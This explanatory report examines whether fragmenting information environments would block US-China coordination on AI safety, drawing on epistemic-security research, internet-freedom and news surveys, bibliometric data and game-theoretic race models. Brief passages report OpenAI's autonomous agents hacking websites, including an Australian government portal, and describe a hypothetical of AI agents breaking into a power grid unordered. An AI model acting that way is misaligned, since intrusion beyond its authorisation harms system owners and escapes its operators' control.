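# Whether a fragmenting global information ecosystem would undermine international coordination on AI safety

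## What is the worry, and what would states have to agree on?

International coordination on AI safety means states adjusting their conduct to one another to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it (for cyberattacks or biological weapons, say) or the systems slip out of human control. It can range from a common definition to a binding limit that inspectors check. Coordination between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, is at the less demanding end of this range. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

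Governments, experts and publics each have their own information environment, meaning the sources, channels and gatekeepers through which they learn about the world, including AI. Fragmentation means that these groups increasingly differ in what information reaches them or which sources they trust. The worry is that fragmentation will leave states unable to agree on how dangerous AI is, and therefore unable to do much about it together. The journalist Maria Ressa, a 2021 Nobel Peace Prize laureate, put it bluntly in remarks that Common Dreams published in January 2026: "We cannot cooperate across borders when we cannot even share the same facts." She named AI alongside nuclear weapons and climate collapse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likewise expects AI-enabled distortion of information to remain an obstacle to dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

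### Epistemic security

A small research literature on epistemic security lies behind such statements. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defined the term as a society's ability to fend off threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. The work was a collaboration between Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Alan Turing Institute and a British defence laboratory. Workshop participants devised six hypothetical crises, including a pandemic, an economic collapse and a state of "epistemic babble" in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, they mapped who would interfere with whom and where the flow of information would break.

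Seger and colleagues found four recurring weaknesses: adversaries and people who make mistakes can disrupt decisions more easily than before; an abundance of information spreads attention thin; insular communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges them; and new technology makes it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* argues that collective action becomes less likely when members of a community lack shared beliefs about the nature of a crisis or about whether a proposed response would work. People who agree about the danger can still fail to act because they disagree about the remedy.

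*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, used the method again. Thirty experts met in September 2025 and worked through four imagined British crises, which *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes for a general audience. In one, hostile states spend months weakening confidence in the banks with exaggerated but plausible stories. Small thefts from accounts then come to light, and rumours spread that these prove a cover-up. Customers rush to withdraw their money, the banking apps become overloaded, and when one bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, the public takes this as confirmation of collapse. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp, made credible by a falling share price, led customers to pull money out of Metro Bank, which was solvent.

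Exercises like these can show how a failure could unfold, but not how often it would. Their record is mildly encouraging. The newsletter distillations/constellations points out in *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026) that one scenario from 2018 was a pandemic with much disinformation and speculation about its origin. Still, one accurate scenario among several is only weak evidence that the exercises are good at prediction.

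All of this work concerns how democracies respond to crises, and applying it to treaties between states is a further step. Seger hinted at that step in a December 2022 magazine article, *Exploring epistemic security*, writing that distrust of outsiders hinders cooperation between societies as well as within them. *Between conspiracy and critique* (Vorlíček, 2026) comes closer to the international level by studying how the dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory challenged the authority of global health institutions.

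Several differences weaken the analogy between a bank run and a treaty. A government facing a run must persuade millions of people within hours, whereas a treaty requires a few delegations, with their own advisers and intelligence services, to agree over months or years. Depositors also mostly want the same outcome, while rival states may want different ones even after reading the same evidence. Another difference strengthens the analogy. A government can use the law to compel citizens who doubt a danger, but nobody can compel a great power that way, so states have to rely on persuasion in some cases where a government could use enforcement at home.

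The worry could hold even if information does not get worse. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argued that the present state of epistemic security is not especially dire, but that there is reason for concern because the level a society needs to handle the risks it faces is rising. If this also applies to states, a world no more divided than it was in 1985 could still be too divided to coordinate on AI safety.

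### The argument and its critics

Applied to states, the worry becomes an argument with four premises.

1. Some serious risks from AI cross borders.
2. No state can manage those risks alone, so states must act jointly.
3. To act jointly, states need a shared risk assessment: a statement of how likely and how bad a danger is that several states accept as a basis for action.
4. Fragmentation prevents states from reaching a shared risk assessment.

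Therefore, fragmentation prevents states from managing these risks. This conclusion follows from the four premises. People who regard fragmentation as a serious obstacle accept all four, though the careful ones would weaken the last two, as CSER did in writing that collective action becomes "less likely". The weaker premises show only that fragmentation makes coordination harder, and then the size of the effect matters more than whether it exists.

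It is widely accepted that AI risks cross borders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that companies develop and deploy AI across national boundaries, so no single actor can deal with some of the hazards alone. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, makes a similar point about AI-enabled cyber operations, biological research, autonomous weapons and large-scale disinformation. For example, OpenAI, an American company, acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out tasks online) had hacked into websites. These included an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

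The need for joint action is more disputed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems. Others would rather seek safety by staying ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Before the September summit, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, as AFP reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On this view, fragmentation hardly matters, because there is little joint action for it to obstruct. But Bessent and Trump have both negotiated with Beijing over AI, so they reject joint action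 only partially at most.

People who think conflicting interests matter far more than divided information usually accept the first two premises and dispute the third. They argue that states need to want the same measure, though they can want it for different reasons and with different estimates of the danger. If they do not want it, agreeing on the facts will not help. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that the value each places on AI for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Her explanation does not involve misinformation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that a company that sincerely wants to be careful cannot credibly promise to stay careful unless someone outside enforces the promise.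 This applies even more strongly to states. Those who consider shared science a precondition of cooperation can reply that a government's view of its interests depends on what it believes, so a leader who thinks loss of control is likely has less reason to race.

Critics can also dispute the claim that fragmentation prevents a shared assessment. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts met in a dialogue that helps inform official talks. They warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported their joint call for both governments to prepare. Although their countries' media systems are about as separate as any two, the experts agreed that the scenario deserves preparation, which falls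 short of agreeing on how probable it is. Analysts who spoke to ABC News called out-of-control AI a shared threat in theory but disagreed about its likelihood. One top safety researcher at the American company Anthropic has put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%, a figure that many Americans reject. Some of the disagreement blamed on fragmentation therefore occurs within countries, among people with access to the same sources.

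### Where the disagreement sits

Suppose that AI agents from an American AI company break into the control system of a Chinese power grid without anyone ordering it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised a similar case in November 2026. The Straits Times quotes LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Information about this event would travel through separate layers. Mass media and online platforms would carry it to the public, and American and Chinese audiences would probably hear different stories about who was to blame. Even within one country, people would disagree about the event. When OpenAI's agents hacked other systems in 2026, the public debated how far such agents can act on their own, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). Another layer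 is science. Researchers in both countries could test whether such agents break into networks without instructions, and compare results. These researchers might form what the political scientist Peter Haas called an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and advise governments on them. Government intelligence, which includes intercepted messages, server records and informants' reports, is the most closed layer because each side withholds it from the other.

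Two countries' intelligence services can stay calm while the public is furious, or distrust each other while scientists remain friendly. Research on epistemic security deals mostly with what citizens see, but officials deciding whether they are under attack would rely on intelligence, so proof that social media audiences have split does not establish that governments have. Governments' accounts do conflict in public, however. In December 2026, HotNews.ro reported in *Sistemele informatice ale mai multor agenţii americane, sparte cu instrumente AI* that American officials suspected hackers with links to China of using an AI tool called Artex to enter several US agencies' systems, including networks that the CIA and FBI use. It also reported the response from China's embassy, which said that Beijing consistently opposes hacking and objected to disinformation for political ends. An ordinary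 reader in either country cannot check these accounts.

In the power grid case, Washington and Beijing might disagree about facts, such as whether the agents acted alone and how likely a repeat is. Better information could in principle settle that. They might instead disagree about values, or how much a given harm matters. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China judges AI's security risks partly by what they mean for the regime and the Communist Party. If the agents had also published internal party documents, Beijing might consider that worse than the damage to the grid, while Washington might consider it an embarrassment. More data on the leak would not settle that disagreement. Or the two might agree on the facts and on how serious the harm was, but have conflicting interests. Beijing might demand the company's records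 and a halt to the system, and Washington might refuse because the records would expose its best technology and a halt would slow it down.

Only the disagreement about facts is directly a problem of information, and it is hard to recognise from outside. A government with something to lose has a strong incentive to profess doubt about the facts, so a public dispute over evidence may actually be a conflict of interests. Conversely, if two governments each wrongly believe that the other wants dominance above all, their factual mistake will look to everyone like an irreconcilable conflict of interests.

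### How much common belief each step needs

On paper, states coordinate by adopting common terms, reaching a shared assessment, agreeing on rules, and finally setting up verification, which means checking by inspection, sensors or data whether a state keeps its commitments. Some of these steps require states to share much more of their beliefs than others do.

Common terms require little agreement, because states can define a word without agreeing on how dangerous the thing is. After the September summit, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred label (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the agreement kept "AI". This mismatch is harmless, since everyone knows which technology is meant. The word "incident" is more troublesome. Stephen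 Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the agreement's text defines the word, and whether it covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. If the two governments define it differently, one will read the other's silence on the new channel as concealment when the other is only using a narrower definition.

A shared assessment requires the most agreement, because states must hold similar views of a harm's probability and severity and also accept the estimate as a reason to act. The US-China dialogue has a more modest goal, which is to exchange views. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that the sides also plan to share practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, though Bessent conceded that their interests will not always align. Common tests would at least give both governments the same kind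 of result to argue about. States also disagree about who should host such work. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

States seem to need less shared belief to agree on a rule than to agree on an assessment. Each state has to think it is better off with the rule than without it, but their reasons can differ. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) concedes that this may sound like low-hanging fruit. Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in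 major military actions. In Xinhua's looser account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) reports both accounts. The two countries thus reached a rule of some kind without publishing a joint estimate of the danger, and they described the rule differently. This is evidence against the premise that joint action needs a shared assessment, but it is weak evidence because the rule is so vague.

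Verification requires the parties to agree on what would count as a breach and to trust the evidence of whether one has occurred, even if they differ about whether AI threatens humanity. That trust is hard to establish when the evidence is inside a rival's laboratories or command posts. Lonergan notes that the September dialogue and channel include no means of verification or enforcement, and classifies them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than arms control. The Shenzhen rule has the same gap. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, they have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. Without those definitions, even an inspector with full access to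 both militaries would not know what counts as a breach.

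## Is the world's information fragmenting?

The worry about AI coordination seems urgent largely because people believe fragmentation is getting worse. Whether it is getting worse depends on the layer of information and on the baseline, the earlier date or expected level used for comparison. For example, Russians have less access to foreign websites than they had a few years ago, but more access to foreign information than they had in 1980.

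### Networks and national internet rules

The American organisation Freedom House rates countries each year on 21 questions about internet freedom. Its latest edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), covers June 2025 to May 2026. Compared with the year before, conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries and improved in 8. It was the 16th consecutive year of global decline. The comparison is rougher than usual because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries. The previous edition, *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson and Baker, 2025), covered 72 countries, of which 28 worsened and 17 improved. The proportion getting worse was similar in both years (39% and then 42%), so the smaller sample probably does not explain the decline.

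A falling score does not always mean fragmentation, however, because the index also covers arrests and surveillance. When police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme, they restricted speech, but Americans could still read the same foreign websites. Blocking and shutdowns are better evidence of fragmentation.

Iran is the clearest case. In January 2026 its government imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days while it suppressed protests. After the United States and Israel attacked the country in February, the government cut off most of the population for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown that Freedom House has recorded. By May, Iranian companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages, which gave access to the global internet at five times the usual price to people who consented to surveillance. Russia has built the means to do something similar. Since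 September 2025 it has kept a register of approved services, including state media, that providers should keep running during a shutdown, and a February 2026 law lets the security service order shutdowns once the president issues a decree. Governments also try to block the virtual private networks (VPNs) that people use to get around such barriers. TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption* (2025) reported that authorities in 21 of 72 countries had tried to block VPNs or similar tools within five years.

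These measures cut off the public much more than the state. Iran's system keeps a privileged few online, presumably including the officials who would negotiate a treaty.

For the United States and China, whose coordination on AI matters most, the index shows little recent change. The American score stayed at 73 out of 100, and China remained among the world's worst environments. China has blocked Facebook and YouTube since 2009. A high barrier already separated the two countries' networks in 2016, so it cannot by itself make coordination harder in 2026 than it was then.

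Democracies are adding national rules too. By June 2026, 10 of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or implemented age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s led platforms to delete about 5 million accounts, although 85% of the children in one early survey said they still used the platforms. Such laws make the internet differ more between countries, but they do little to change what adults can learn about a danger.

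### News habits, trust and echo chambers

The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys news audiences every year. The latest survey ran online in January and February 2026, with quotas for age and gender (Tobitt, Press Gazette, 2026), and reached about 2,000 people in each of 48 markets. The institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that, on average, 37% said they trusted most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the series began in 2015. Trust fell in 29 markets. In the United States it was 25% overall and 15% among Americans on the political right.

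Average trust in the news is a poor measure of fragmentation, which concerns differences between groups. If trust fell by the same amount everywhere, for the same reasons, groups would be no further apart. The low figure for the American right is more relevant, though a gap in one year does not show that the gap is growing.

The evidence from people's news habits is mixed. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of news, at 54% of respondents, ahead of television at 52% and news organisations' own websites and apps at 51%. A few companies run the main platforms almost everywhere, with 43% of respondents getting news on Facebook and 34% on YouTube. But people on the same platform can see different things, and the mix of platforms varies by country. More than half of respondents in Thailand and Kenya use TikTok for news, compared with 10% in the United States and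 7% in Britain.

The survey gives little support to the influential claim that platforms shut people into echo chambers, where they meet only views like their own. Only 12% of respondents rely entirely on social media and video networks for news, although that is double the 2020 figure. Just 3% say that individual online creators meet all their news needs, and people who follow creators use more traditional media than the average respondent. Respondents who want impartial news outnumber those who want news that agrees with them by more than two to one.

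Defenders of the echo-chamber account can reply that these habits are self-reported, and that someone may use five outlets with the same politics. They can also argue that a small closed group matters a great deal if it includes legislators or their most active supporters. Both replies have some merit, but they describe a narrower problem than a public divided into closed groups.

The larger problem with applying this debate to international coordination is that it concerns individuals within a country. A Russian who reads ten newspapers and watches three channels is not in an echo chamber by the usual measures, yet the state may control all of them. The Reuters Institute's survey does not cover mainland China or Russia, so it cannot show whether Chinese and American audiences are moving apart.

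### Joint research by Americans and Chinese

Analysts usually measure scientific contact between the United States and China by counting papers with authors in both countries. Because China's output has grown so quickly, the result depends heavily on what they divide the count by. Suppose that American researchers publish 100 papers a year throughout, while Chinese output rises from 25 to 100 and joint papers rise from 10 to 15. The count grows by half, and joint work rises from 10% to 15% of American papers but falls from 40% to 15% of Chinese ones.

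*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) examined 496,577 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. The share of American papers with Chinese co-authors grew, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors slipped from 2017 onward.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, uses a baseline that takes both countries' growth into account. It defines collaboration intensity as

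$$I = \frac{C}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}$$

where C is the amount of joint work and R_A and R_B are the two countries' total outputs. In the example above, intensity falls from 0.20 to 0.15. ASPI applied the measure to more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, giving a joint paper less weight when authors from other countries also took part. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article in ASPI's own magazine, reported that US-Chinese collaboration peaked in 2019 and that its intensity was drifting back towards the level of 2005. Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, and in slightly more than a quarter by the end of the series in 2024.

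Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, instead compared actual collaboration between each pair of countries with the level expected if partners matched at random. For each year, they generated random networks in which every country kept, on average, its actual number of partners and joint papers. They also examined citations, which matter here because researchers can learn from people they never work with. Between 2000 and 2021, joint AI papers by Americans and Chinese increased, as did citations between the two countries, but both fell further below the expected level.

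Geopolitics cannot fully explain that result, because the most productive countries of the European Union also moved apart from one another by the same measure, even though countries such as France and Germany have no sanctions against each other. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel drew closer to both the United States and China, so the world does not divide neatly into two camps, and these countries could carry findings between the two. Science as a whole has also become more international. The share of science and engineering papers by teams from several countries rose from 16% in 2003 to nearly 23% in 2022, according to Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023).

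Studies differ on when joint work on AI stopped growing. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, counted 9,660 US-Chinese AI papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025, dated the peak of international collaboration to 2017–2021 and called the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation". Zhang told The Wire China, for its article *The AI Science Separation* (2026), that the US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. The studies use different databases, which may explain some of the difference.

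Even so, much joint work continues. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covered 13 leading AI conferences up to mid-2024. The United States and China were still the largest pair of collaborating countries between 2020 and 2024, with about 12.4% of all international collaboration. In machine learning, the subfield behind today's most capable systems, their share was only about 8%. The paper attributes the lower share to worsening relations between the two governments, but it did not test this explanation.

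### Did politics cause the decline?

ASPI attributes the falling share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors to security policies, and the timing fits. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that mostly prosecuted academics. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) offers a different explanation. China's total output grew from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, mostly because purely domestic papers rose from about 464,000 to 1.08 million. By subtraction, papers with foreign co-authors also rose, from roughly 140,000 to 230,000, but their share fell from 23% to 18%. If security rules had driven the change, the share should have fallen most in sensitive fields. Instead, it fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and physics, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology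 and dentistry.

But Wagner's figures cover China's work with all countries, so they could hide a switch from American partners to others. *Global research collaboration is changing*, by the data company Clarivate, separates the partners. It shows that China's joint output with Britain, Germany and Australia dipped in 2021–2022 and then recovered, while its joint output with the United States has fallen since 2019. The growth of Chinese science and the pandemic should have affected all these partnerships in broadly the same way, so the American exception suggests that politics did play a part. It does not show which policy mattered. Joint papers with Britain recovered even though British public funding for joint projects with China dropped from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, according to The Strategist.

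A dispute in March 2026 showed how a publication rule can divide researchers even after it is withdrawn. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions on a US sanctions list. The list included 873 Chinese entities, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott. NeurIPS reversed the rule within four days and apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The China Association for Science and Technology nevertheless stopped funding attendance and kept its decision not to count that year's NeurIPS papers when it assesses scientists' achievements. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look politically incorrect at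 home.

Other barriers affect the movement of people. American scientists told The Wire China that visa restrictions on Chinese researchers had hindered contact, and some now hesitate even to give talks at Chinese universities. The Next Web reported in *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) that the movement of AI talent to the United States from all countries has dropped by 89% since 2017. The formal US-China science agreement survives in a narrower form negotiated by the Biden administration. Papers take months or years to appear, so the latest publication counts may not yet reflect the events of 2026.

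Joint papers are also becoming a poorer guide to what researchers know. Companies now produce more than 90% of notable AI models, and the developers of the most capable ones disclose the least about them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If a company finds a dangerous capability and publishes nothing, American academics may know as little about it as Chinese ones. Counts of international papers cannot detect this gap between companies and everyone else. The studies cited here also don't count papers on AI safety separately.

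### Which layers have separated?

The present looks well connected compared with the Cold War. For much of the period between 1948 and 1988, the Soviet Union jammed Western radio stations, and its citizens needed official permission to travel abroad. No index like Freedom House's covers those decades, so nobody can quantify the difference, but it was large. China had 290,086 students in the United States in 2021–2022, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Recent Trends in China's Collaborative Research with Developed Countries* (2026). The Soviet Union never sent anywhere near that many. This deeper separation did not prevent the arms control treaties of that era, which is evidence against the claim that today's fragmentation rules out agreement.

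Over the past decade, Iran and Russia have cut their publics off from the global internet more often and more thoroughly, and since about 2019 American and Chinese researchers have written a smaller share of their papers together. Both trends are well documented. The evidence that news audiences have become closed off from one another is much weaker. Trust in news has fallen, but most people in the surveyed countries still use several kinds of sources.

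No long-running measure compares what Americans and Chinese hear about the dangers of AI, which is the comparison that matters most. Surveys of attitudes to AI risk record what people believe, but not which sources led them to believe it. The 10% of respondents who now get news from AI chatbots add another unknown, because different models may give them different answers. There is also no public measure of government intelligence, so even if Washington's and Beijing's secret assessments of AI had moved much further apart or much closer together since 2019, these statistics would not show it.

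## Must states share an estimate of the danger before they can agree?

The American and Chinese governments may hold very different private estimates of the danger from AI. Game theory can help show whether an agreement requires them to hold similar beliefs, or whether quite different beliefs could lead them to the same choice, though it cannot reveal what they believe. A game-theoretic model specifies the players, their choices and what each outcome is worth to them. Its stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, are those in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

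### A race between two states

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at almost all economically relevant work) often argue that each state would keep racing whatever the other did. In October 2025 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone.

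Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used a model of two states to find out when racing really is in a state's interest. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Pausing means slowing down to make the technology as safe as possible, so a state that pauses can still win. Five quantities determine the result:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state leads the other. It is 0 when they are equal.
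- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, relative to the value of 1 for winning safely. It can be greater than 1.
- The safety level, s, is the probability that the winner keeps control of what it builds. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.
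- The technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead in capability matters. The larger it is, the weaker the link between leading and winning.

The 15% risk from racing is a rough figure that draws on surveys of AI researchers. Among more than 2,700 researchers surveyed, between 38% and 51% thought catastrophic outcomes were at least 10% likely.

When both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability

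$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

which is 50% for equal states. A state that races against a pausing rival improves its odds by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ. The expected value for state i, facing state j, is

$$EU_i = P(\text{win})\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C] + P(\text{lose})\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C]$$

The first bracket covers the case where state i wins, then either keeps control and receives 1 or loses control and suffers C. The second covers the case where the rival wins, and the rival's safety level then determines the outcome for both states.

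From this equation Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for each state. Let L be the probability that the state would lose if both made the same choice. It prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,L - 1$$

and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,L - 1$$

Four patterns can result. If C is high enough, the only stable outcome is that both states pause, which the paper calls Safe Harmony. If C is too low, the only stable outcome is a race, called Preemption. In between, under Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and each state wants to pause only if it expects the other to. Under Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the state behind races to overtake it.

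If two equal states have W = 1, σ = 0.2 and s = 0.85, then B = 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 and L = 0.5, and the thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16. Suppose C is 1. If both states pause, each has an expected value of 0.5. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning from 50% to 68%, but the risk of disaster lowers its expected value to 0.48, so it has no reason to cheat, and the pause holds if both states expect it to. If the rival is already racing, however, pausing has an expected value of only 0.22, compared with 0.28 for racing.

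Roussel and colleagues argue that the cost governments perceive is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes that followed it. This evidence only modestly supports a claim about two rival governments, because the polls are American and founding an institute is a much smaller commitment than pausing. Roussel and colleagues also say σ represents doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ actually measures how much luck decides the winner.

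### Two states with different fears

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work. The model is easy to extend to differing beliefs because each state's thresholds depend only on its own C. The outcomes below come from that extension, not from the paper. They use the numbers from the last example and assume that each state knows the other's C.

| State A's C | State B's C | Gap | Stable outcome |
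|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Both pause, or both race |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Both race |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | A races, B pauses |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Both race |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Both pause |

The two states' estimates of the danger differ by the same amount in the first two rows, but only the first pair can reach a mutual pause. In the second row, state A's estimate is below 0.76, so A races whatever B does, and B's estimate is not high enough for it to pause alone. The pair in the fourth row also race, even though they almost agree about the danger.

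Both states in the fourth pair would be better off with a mutual pause, worth 0.5 to each, than with a race, worth about 0.35 to A and 0.34 to B. But they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating although both lose if both cheat. They lack a way to punish cheating, and a joint scientific report confirming their estimates would not provide one. With reliable inspection and penalties, they could sign an agreement even though their estimates of the danger are fairly low.

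In the last row, wider disagreement makes the pause more secure. If both states had a C of 1, each would have to trust the other to pause. When B's C is 3, B will pause whatever A does, and A, knowing this, does best to pause too. This depends on A knowing how much B fears the danger. If A were unsure what B would do, it would need less trust in B the more it feared the danger itself. With a C of 1, A should pause only if it thought B at least 70% likely to pause, but with a C of 2 that threshold falls to about 6%.

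C measures only how bad a catastrophe would be, but states can also disagree about how likely one is. Suppose each state makes its own estimate, r, of the chance that a state that wins by racing loses control, and that the speed gained by racing stays fixed. A state then prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if r(1 + C) is at least about 0.26. The 1 represents the prize, which the winner also loses in a catastrophe. For a state that puts r at 5% and C at 10, r(1 + C) is 0.55, and for one that puts r at 20% and C at 1, it is 0.40. Both values are above the threshold, so each state would pause if the other did, even though their estimates differ fourfold on probability and tenfold on severity.

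In this model, which side of a threshold each state is on matters more than how far apart the states are. That weakens the premise that joint action needs a shared risk assessment. Beliefs still matter, because a change in one state's estimate from 0.7 to 0.8 could decide whether a pause is possible.

The thresholds depend on the states' interests. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.23 and 1.2, and the pair at 0.5 and 0.6 can both pause without either state changing its estimate of the danger. Position in the race also matters, even when the estimates are identical. Suppose both states have a C of 1, but one leads by enough to have a 73% chance of winning when they make the same choice. The leader pauses and the follower races. The follower would need a C of about 1.57 to join a pause.

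Both results lend some support to the view that conflicting interests matter far more than information. But W is itself partly a belief, because nobody has yet seen what a lead in superintelligence is worth and governments have to rely on forecasts. A government that hears only from people who expect the winner to take everything will race in situations where a better-informed one might not.

### When effort is a matter of degree

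The race model has sharp thresholds partly because it allows only two choices. Many commitments vary by degree, such as how much testing to require before a company releases an AI system. Economists have studied this kind of choice mostly in the case of pollution, where each country bears the full cost of limiting its own pollution and shares the benefit with everyone.

*A Dynamic Game of Emissions Pollution with Uncertainty and Learning* (Masoudi, Santugini and Zaccour, 2015) models countries that are not bound by a treaty and emit a pollutant that accumulates and harms them all. The countries do not know how fast nature absorbs the pollutant. Each starts with its own beliefs about the rate, knows what the others believe, and revises its beliefs as evidence comes in.

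If one country becomes more optimistic, it emits more and total emissions rise. The other countries emit less in response only if they also compete with it in the same markets, where its extra output lowers the price of what they sell. With two countries, the equations imply that the other country cuts its emissions by γ/2 times the optimist's increase, where γ measures how strongly the two compete. Because γ is always below 2, the cut is always smaller than the increase.

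This model has no threshold between acting and not acting. Total emissions depend on the sum of the countries' beliefs, with more weight on the beliefs of countries that pollution harms more, so here too a wider gap between beliefs need not change the total. If one country grows more optimistic and another more worried by an offsetting amount, they disagree more but total emissions stay the same.

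Sakamoto (2015) points out in *Public bads, heterogeneous beliefs, and the value of information* that disagreement can still be expensive. Each further step usually costs a country more than the last. Suppose that doing *a* units costs a country *a*²/2 in total. Two countries that each do 5 units pay 25 between them. If the worried country does 8 and the relaxed one does 2, they pay 34 for the same protection. Both could be better off if they divided the work more evenly and one compensated the other, but they would first have to agree on who compensates whom.

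Sakamoto shows that a trustworthy scientific report can do harm even though it brings countries' beliefs closer together. When countries underestimate a danger, a report moves their estimates towards the truth, brings those estimates closer to one another, and makes the countries more certain. The first two effects help, but the third reduces effort if governments dislike uncertainty, because such governments do extra work as insurance against the unknown. When countries underestimate the danger only slightly, the loss of this extra work can outweigh the other two effects, so that total effort falls. If they were also about as confident in their own beliefs as the new science justifies, every country ends up worse off.

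Sakamoto concludes that scientific bodies should publish assessments only when they have something substantially new. That advice depends on an assumption about how governments respond to uncertainty. In the model, harm grows steadily with pollution, so each unit of effort provides some protection. If the harm instead comes all at once past a threshold, effort that isn't enough to avoid crossing it provides no protection, and uncertainty about where the threshold lies can discourage people from trying.

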